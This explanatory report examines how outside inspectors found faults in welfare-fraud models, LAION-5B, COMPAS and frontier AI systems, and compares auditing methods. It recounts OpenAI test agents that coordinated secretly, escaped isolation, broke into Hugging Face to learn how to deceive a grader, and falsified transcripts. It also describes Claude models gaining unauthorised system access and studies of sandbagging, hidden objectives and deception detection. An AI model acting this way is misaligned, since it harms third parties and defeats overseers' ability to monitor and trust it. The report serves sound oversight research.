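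Journalists from the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED later used freedom-of-information laws to ask several European cities for details of such systems. Rotterdam disclosed the most, including the model itself and its code. The journalists could therefore change one characteristic of an invented welfare recipient and see how the score changed, much as the auditor did with the bank's loan model. Constantaras, Geiger and colleagues (2023) reported in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

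The model had learned from the files of people the city had already investigated. Those files can only record violations by people officials chose to investigate, so a model trained on them may learn whom officials tend to suspect as well as the signs of fraud. Unequal scores alone do not prove this, since groups may also differ in how often they break the rules. To separate the two explanations, the city would need results from investigations of people chosen at random.

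Outsiders could inspect the dataset LAION-5B without permission because anyone could download it. The German non-profit LAION released it in March 2022. It contains links to more than five billion images on the web, with captions, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. A fault in the dataset can pass into every model trained on it, even though the dataset makes no decisions itself.

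David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public AI training dataset of about five billion entries, for images of child sexual abuse. Opening such images would be unlawful for most researchers, so Thiel used the dataset's own safety scores to pick out likely entries and compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The dataset had by then been public for 21 months. The suspected entries were a tiny share of the dataset, but the true number was probably higher because fingerprints mainly catch images already known to the authorities.

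LAION withdrew the dataset within days and released a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. It could not recall copies already downloaded or models already trained on the data. The dataset's openness made the discovery possible, but it also allowed the faulty data to spread beforehand.

### Amsterdam opens its model before using it

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to flag welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The city chose a type of model whose workings staff could follow, limited it to 15 characteristics, and left out nationality and gender. Before using the model on real applications, the city consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the whole project, in part because its members objected to treating applicants as suspects.

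*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes a model that Amsterdam tested for flagging welfare applications to investigate. In early tests on past cases, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The city's developers nearly eliminated the gap by reweighting the training examples. But in a three-month pilot on new applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

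In the pilot, the correction that had worked on the old cases failed on the new ones, a weakness that neither a readable model nor a consultation could have ruled out. Part of the reversal may be chance, because one pilot contains few wrongly flagged people in each group. But Amsterdam had enough evidence to stop whether or not the bias was real, since the model did no better than the staff. Rotterdam, by contrast, had scored people for four years before it stopped. Amsterdam's openness gave officials a record of warnings and test results that made the project easier to end, though it did not make the model fair.

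### A disputed finding: COMPAS

Outsiders and developers may agree on the numbers but disagree about whether there is an error. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, then called Northpointe, kept the formula secret. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them the police arrested again within two years.

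Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias* that, among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, COMPAS had rated 47.7% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28.0% of black defendants. Matthews and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to be wary of software in criminal justice generally.

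Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. In *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016), Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan argued that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone, and that COMPAS scores did. In ProPublica's data, the police rearrested nearly equal shares of the black and white defendants whom COMPAS rated as medium or high risk (63% and 59%).

Both sides' figures can be right. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* that the two kinds of fairness generally cannot hold together. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV be the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. Then:

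FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting the people the tool flags. It correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and it makes (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the share wrongly flagged by the share of non-reoffenders, 1 − p, gives the FPR, the rate at which the tool wrongly flags non-reoffenders. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their FPRs must differ.

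An invented example shows the size of the effect. In one group of 1,000 people, 500 reoffend, and in another group of 1,000, 300 do. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of those who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders whom the tool flags | 200 | 120 |
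| Non-reoffenders in total | 500 | 700 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 17% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, as Northpointe wanted, but an innocent member of group A is more than twice as likely to get one. The developer could equalise the rates of wrong flags by using a different threshold for each group, but a flag would then mean something different in each. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or in special cases such as perfect prediction. In Broward County, the police rearrested about 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants.

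The dispute over COMPAS is about which mistakes a court should try hardest to avoid, so seeing the formula would not settle it. Seeing the formula might help with another problem, which is that both sides' tests treat a new arrest as if it were a new crime. If the police are more likely to arrest black people for the same conduct, the scores and the tests will both reflect that difference. Obermeyer and colleagues checked the health-care algorithm with essentially the same kind of test as Northpointe, asking whether a score meant the same thing for black and white patients. They found the bias because they compared the scores with illness as well as with cost, but nobody has an equivalent record of all the crimes that people commit.

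### Which access exposed which error

The outsiders' access largely determined which errors they could establish.

| What outsiders could examine | Type of error they could establish | System |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, and records of what happened later | Poor accuracy; unequal mistakes between groups | Epic's sepsis model; COMPAS (disputed) |
| Inputs, scores, later outcomes and the quantity the system was built to predict | A target that did not match the system's purpose | Health-care cost algorithm |
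| Source code | An undisclosed change to the method | Forensic Statistical Tool |
| The trained model and its code | Personal characteristics that raised a score | Rotterdam's fraud model |
| Training data | Illegal material among the examples | LAION-5B |
| Test results and a live pilot | A bias correction that failed on new cases; no gain over staff | Smart Check |

Outsiders relied heavily on records of outcomes to find these errors, although such records are not part of an AI system and the usual levels of access do not cover them. The Michigan researchers could show that the sepsis model performed badly without publishing anything about its internals, because their hospital had records of which patients had become ill. Someone with all of the model's weights but no patient records could not have calculated how many cases it missed. Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of face-analysis programs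 likewise relied on outputs and photographs with known answers.

Finding the cause of an error usually required more information than detecting it. The defence lawyers in New York knew of a discrepancy for years before they could explain it from the source code. Even outcome records would have helped them little, because the true contributors to a crime-scene sample are normally unknown. Matthews and colleagues could measure FST's mistakes only because the laboratory had mixed the validation samples itself, so the contributors were known.

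### The errors that nobody found

These cases all became known because someone had access, looked and found something worth publishing, so they exclude errors that nobody has discovered. Matthews and colleagues note that a defendant harmed by FST's hidden function could not have known that the program had dropped helpful data. A patient left out of a care programme may not even know that an algorithm was involved.

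The known cases also come from places where outsiders happened to have access. Michigan's researchers worked for a customer of Epic, a judge opened FST to inspection, freedom-of-information laws applied to Rotterdam, and LAION had put its data online. A private company that builds a model for its own use may have no customers with outcome records and no duty to answer requests from journalists. The lack of scandals about such models is therefore weak evidence that they work well. Outsiders often don't check even when they could. Wong, Currey and colleagues say that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without first testing them on their own patients.

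There is also a bias in the other direction, because inspections that find nothing wrong attract little attention. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of several Epic models. The original sepsis model had a pooled AUC of 0.65, far below Epic's figures. But a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital had a pooled AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.73 Epic had reported. A reader who knew only about the sepsis model would trust Epic's other claims too little.

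The cases show that serious design errors can survive for years in systems that affect many people, but not how common such errors are or what share of them outsiders catch. Two independent inspections of the same system would give a rough estimate of its total number of errors, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose that one team finds 20 errors and another finds 15, with 5 on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's errors, which suggests that it finds about a quarter of all errors. Its 15 errors would then imply a total of about 60. The two teams have found 30 different errors between them, so about 30 remain. If both teams tend to miss the same kinds of errors, their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate will be too low.

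## What have outside investigators found inside frontier AI companies?

The outsiders in the hospital, court and city cases mostly worked without the developer's help. Frontier AI companies hold most of the equivalent evidence, including unreleased models, internal test results and records of actions by their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. Outsiders usually need the company's permission to see this evidence. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave permission several times to METR, a non-profit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models. The most detailed of the resulting reports is about an attack by OpenAI's agents.

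### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and tells it to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Some agents began leaving messages for others on an internal service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. They also used this service to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

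Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, the company's staff connected the intrusion to their own agents on 20 July, while investigating an alert about OpenAI's systems, and told the public the next day. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

### The terms of the investigation

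*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes work by two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. It was published on the same day as OpenAI's report. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which are records of what an agent did during a task. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

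The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What reasoning did they give?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also chose the period examined, 26 June to 13 July.

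OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work, a power that can threaten an investigator's independence. It limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators also could not query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done, but not rerun the model under different conditions to see what would have changed its behaviour.

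### What the later visits changed

OpenAI originally invited the investigators for two days. They began with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the agents' message board. During the visit, OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the board, which had 1.2 million entries. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

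On the second visit, the investigators traced messages back to the agents that had written them and found that the transcripts they had covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at about 30%. It had selected those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it used a simpler rule and supplied about 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. The investigators tested the new set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and a likely author for another six. They estimate that the final set covers slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board.

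From this fuller record, Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

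On the third visit, the investigators also learned that a name that kept appearing on the board, which they had thought was a project phase, was the name of an agent. That agent had sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. They also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries, and all those the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Their report would have included neither discovery if they had written it after the planned two days.

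### Why the agents attacked

A design error in the test was part of the cause. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible, because the flaw an agent must exploit cannot give it access to the hidden data. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden data without exploiting the flaw. But they had read a paper about the test, and their chains of thought show that they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had. Instead, hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive the grader, and many joined the attack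 on Hugging Face hoping to learn how the grader worked.

Agents often acknowledged in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task. A few held back. One, for example, vetoed another's proposal to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried to. The agents often wrote about getting past automated security checks but seldom about hiding from people.

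Hugging Face could not have learned most of this from its own records. A victim's logs may show what an intruder did, but only OpenAI had the transcripts containing the evidence about why the agents did it.

### The limits of the evidence

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so the three investigators could not read them all. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent left out a lot of data when preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out deliberate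 deception by the analysts. They believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the job would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

Some falsified transcripts may also have gone undetected, since a sufficiently skilful forgery might leave no trace. The investigators think this unlikely because they found only crude attempts, and would have expected to see some of intermediate skill if there were skilful ones. The copy of the message board may also be unreliable. OpenAI made it on 20 July, and agents had gained control of a system running the service by the day before. The investigators saw no successful deletions but had no transcripts from that day.

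These weaknesses matter less for the number of agents on the board, which rests on a large body of records that the investigators tested for completeness. The findings about motives depend more heavily on the AI analysts. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, an AI analyst found an interest in the grader in 97 and an interest in task solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. The investigators did not have time to check those classifications carefully.

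### How OpenAI's account differs

The two reports overlap less than their shared subject suggests.

| Subject | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs before the attack | Brief account of June and early July | Events from April onwards, including early alerts |
| Damage to Hugging Face | Outline, relying partly on the two companies' timelines | Agents ran code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories |
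| Agents' reasoning and teamwork | Detailed account with counts and quotations | General description |
| Origins in training | Outside the agreed scope | Review of past training runs |
| Later attack on OpenAI's own systems | Outside the agreed scope | Account of events up to 19 July |
| Repairs | Outside the agreed scope | Plans for isolation, monitoring, training and incident response |

OpenAI's account of the warning signs is the most damaging part of either report. Agents began leaving messages for one another in May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents taking the ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over the software service. The responders shut it down and replaced it, and testing resumed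 on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the messages.

OpenAI also examined how the behaviour developed. It found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for cheating or for breaking out of its assigned environment, and that the model tried to probe that environment more often as one training run went on. The investigators could not have learned this from transcripts of the attack alone. OpenAI's report also makes claims that affect the company's reputation. One is that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The agreed scope did not allow the investigators to check that claim.

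The reports differ on the agents' main motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. The independent report gives more weight to learning about the grader. Its AI analysts classified this as the main motive of about 60% of the sampled agents, compared with roughly 30% for finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions more securely would do little to stop an agent that is trying to deceive the grader. But the investigators say the two motives were often hard to separate.

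The two reports also differ on the falsified records. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but the investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so theirs could not address the discrepancy.

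When OpenAI called in the investigators, it already knew about the attack and had most of the evidence. The investigators gave the public a more detailed explanation of the agents' behaviour and a measure of how complete the evidence was. Their questions also led OpenAI to assemble a much fuller set of transcripts, and OpenAI says their work informed its own analysis. But the public still has only OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the early warnings.

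### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Companies also invite outsiders to judge their arguments about risk when no incident has occurred. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in early 2026. The assessment covered the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR has since reviewed parts of the reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models.

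Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a long section on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The section's argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic published a redacted version and gave METR the internal one.

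Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on that internal report, and call their review relatively lightweight. They agreed to do it before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers say Anthropic's comments did not change their conclusions.

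The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their reasoning is therefore less reassuring over time than Anthropic's own argument, because it weakens as models become more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

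The internal report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from these examples that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They told readers this, but they did not discover a fault that the company had missed, because Anthropic already knew about the examples. Readers cannot see the examples, so they have to rely on METR's judgement.

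METR has been more critical of Anthropic's reasoning about automated research and development, in which AI could speed up dangerous advances by doing the research itself. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from such automation by Claude Opus 4.6, or by any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on additional non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This was a criticism of the argument, not a finding that the models were dangerous. METR (2026) also published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and said it expected Anthropic to make similar changes in the public version.

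For the August report, Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive other data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold, a level of ability meant to prompt concern before the danger becomes serious. An outside opinion is useful here even if the company has all the same facts, because a company may be slow to conclude that its own product has crossed such a threshold.

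### An incident found while preparing for inspection

METR's involvement at Anthropic also helped to uncover an incident before METR had examined the evidence. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed some transcripts of models with internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in the missed transcripts.

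In all four incidents, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the open internet. An outside partner had built the tests. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

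This somewhat supports the idea that companies take more care when they expect an inspection. Anthropic found the missing transcripts while assembling evidence for someone else, though it might have found them anyway. However, the example is about care in searching for faults, not in building models.

### Tests by government institutes

Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test companies' models, and in 2025 they told OpenAI about flaws it had not found. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser and other software for its user. The center found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. Its test attack combined ordinary software flaws with an attack on the AI model, and worked about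 half the time. OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards that OpenAI uses to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people misuse biology. OpenAI gave the institute information and model versions that ordinary users could not get. The institute submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes and improving the filters that detect dangerous requests. These weaknesses can be harder to eliminate than ordinary software flaws because users can phrase a forbidden request in countless ways.

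Testing powerful models can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. On 4 August 2026 the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and was running it without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and those in Anthropic's own tests partly to poor operational security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies when it released earlier models, so the institute's test showed what these known faults could lead to on the open internet.

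## How much access does an inspector need?

The Michigan researchers exposed a weak sepsis model without seeing its internals, while the investigators at OpenAI read the private reasoning of its agents but could not run the model behind most of the attack. Inspections can therefore be useful with very different kinds of access. Inspectors usually ask for more, but companies prefer to give less, citing trade secrets and security. Researchers have begun to measure how much the extra access helps, partly by planting faults in models and seeing who can find them.

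### What black-box testing misses

Casper and colleagues argue that an inspector who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot carry out a rigorous audit, mainly because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. Although a failed test proves that a fault exists, a thousand passed tests prove little about the untested inputs. If a model fails on one input in 10,000, an inspector who tries 1,000 random inputs has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. She would need to try about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Random testing may never reveal a failure that depends on a phrase ordinary users never type.

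Black-box access also hides how the parts of a system work together. Many chatbots have filters that block some requests and replies, and an outsider who gets a refusal cannot tell whether it came from the model or from a filter. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a language model to explain itself does not solve these problems, because its explanation often doesn't match the process that produced its answer.

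An inspector who has a model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use the result to search for inputs that make the model fail. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using open models whose weights they had, and then tried the attacks on the closed models.

Internal access can even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. A black-box inspector can only collect conversations in which this does not seem to happen. An inspector with access to the model's activations can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the activations probably don't contain the information the model would need to pander to the user. The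 classifier might also fail because it is a poor one, so its failure isn't proof.

Outside-the-box access, such as access to a developer's code and internal test results, saves inspectors time and helps them decide what to test. Developers may spend weeks or months finding settings that work for further training, and an inspector without their code would have to repeat that work. Internal test results let her see what the company has already tested.

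Casper and colleagues call white-box and thorough outside-the-box access "necessary but not sufficient" for rigour. If they mean necessary for every audit, the Michigan study is a counterexample. Their argument is stronger when the inspector wants to rule out a rare failure or explain a known one. They argue mostly from what each method makes possible, and do not compare the results of inspectors with and without deep access.

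### Anthropic's auditing game

An auditing game makes that comparison possible. One team plants a fault in a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know the right answer, which nobody does in a real audit.

Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective concerning reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human ratings. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic planted the objective. Researchers first trained the model on invented documents about some 50 supposed biases in reward models, such as higher scores for answers that recommend films or add needless decimal places. They then trained it to exploit all but five of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. In the replication, the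 model also exploited the five it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits.

Four human teams investigated Anthropic's model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found its objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the successful teams had access to the weights and training data, and the team that could only send inputs and read outputs did not find the objective.

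This is the clearest result in favour of deep access, but only one team had to work without it. The game also does not separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, which contained the invented documents and so nearly revealed the answer. When Anthropic later set AI agents to play the same game, a single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, tools for interpreting the model's internals and for searching its training data were key to winning. A real company's data is unlikely to describe a fault so plainly, so the game may exaggerate how much searching it would help.

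The replication team tested the open copy of the model without using its internals. They asked it to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and to complete a third-person description of its odd behaviour. These methods had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, respectively, in Anthropic's original game, but they almost never worked on the copy. When the researchers looked inside the copy, they found a feature that became active when the model exploited a bias. But it was also active on text about chemistry and technology, and they were unsure whether an auditor who noticed it would have worked out the objective.

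### Games in which deep access was not enough

A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it could, which leads inspectors to underestimate it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game organised by the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A second team received the weights of all five and had 160 person-hours to decide which ones sandbagged.

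The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It said it was confident that only one was fit to deploy, and that model was a sandbagger. It also thought each of the three honest models was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, partly because the first team had given some of the models odd but harmless habits. A tool that read the models' activations showed signs of deception in a sandbagger, but the harmless habits also triggered false alarms, and the inspectors did not trust the tool enough to rely on it.

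The inspectors then had another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore its full performance, which exposed the model they had wanted to deploy. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, in part because they ran out of time to try the method on every model and test. Later analysis suggests that with more time they would have caught the other sandbagger and cleared one more honest model. The method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because the same training sometimes improves honest models too. According to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the most promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

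Five models and one team of inspectors are too few to show how often such audits fail. The first team had also built its models to fool inspectors, which may make them harder to catch than models that develop a fault by accident. Anthropic had more success with models trained to sabotage the company without concealing it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of two harmless models.

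*AuditBench* compares inspection tools on a larger scale, using 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated every model with one set of tools at a time, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the models, and in 52% to 58% with the three best tools. Those tools were all black-box, and each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and collect the replies.

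Tools that read or altered the models' internals helped less. They raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models with stronger training in concealment. One tool, meant to make models more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%. It often led models to report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads, which a better investigator might have ignored. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that as agents improve, results will depend less on how a tool is packaged.

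All of these games used planted faults. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviour that arose by itself. In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function whose two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in one of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

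Karvonen and colleagues showed AI agents many conversations like this and asked them to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. The agents with tools predicted no better than those that saw only the conversation. The tools usually revealed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. One tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, explicitly stated that link for 0.6% of the edits that changed the model's behaviour.

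The researchers established the right answers with black-box access alone, by editing prompts and sampling the replies. A complete investigation cost about one or two dollars. Casper and colleagues warned that black-box methods often fail to identify what caused a decision, but an inspector who can afford to query the model many times can test a suspected cause directly. She would still not learn why Gemma came to rely on the names of inputs, because that depends on its training.

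### Varying access, data and computing power together

The best tools in *AuditBench* made up for limited access by sending more prompts, at the cost of more computing. Goyal and colleagues set out to measure such exchanges. For each of three audit questions, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to work out the answer from whatever an inspector could see. They varied three resources:

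- **Access:** the model's final answer, then the raw score or probabilities behind it, then its internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output.
- **Data:** the number of queries, each with the model's response.
- **Computing power:** the size of the probe, measured by the number of values that training can adjust.

The researchers trained probes 64 times for every combination of the three resources and checked the results against known answers. If two combinations do equally well, an inspector who cannot get one resource can ask for more of another.

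**Fairness gaps.** One question was how differently a model treats two groups on average:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of many sizes. A larger probe reduced the average error in estimating the gap by 0.02 to 0.10. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

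The gap in approval rates depends only on the model's outputs, so an inspector with enough outputs needs little else and can estimate the gap without the model's weights. Suppose a bank approves about half of the applicants in each of two groups. An estimate of the gap has a standard error of about 10 percentage points with 50 applicants from each group, and about 1 percentage point with 5,000 from each.

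Suppose an inspector asks how a bank's model treats one application, and the bank sends back the model's answer to a different one. Goyal and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect this kind of falsified answer in 1,500 small classifiers. They scored the probe by AUROC, called AUC in the sepsis studies, which here measures how reliably the probe rates falsified answers as more suspicious than honest ones.

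Given only the final label, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing. More queries and larger probes did not help, because "approved" looks the same whichever application it belongs to. On average, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input, which probably retains traces of the application the model really processed, added 0.05. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.7, so the probe would still make many mistakes.

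The probe's last task was to detect whether a language model's reply was a lie. Four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters were told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and then said whether statements were true. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table shows its average AUROC.

| Transcripts available | Without internal layers | With one internal layer |
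|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Access to one internal layer helped slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts, and the best result needed both. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the AUROC on average, so an inspector would have gained little from access to all of them. The need for access also varied between models. With only the text of the replies, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for a model from Mistral. A rule that gives inspectors just enough access to test one model could therefore give them too little to test another.

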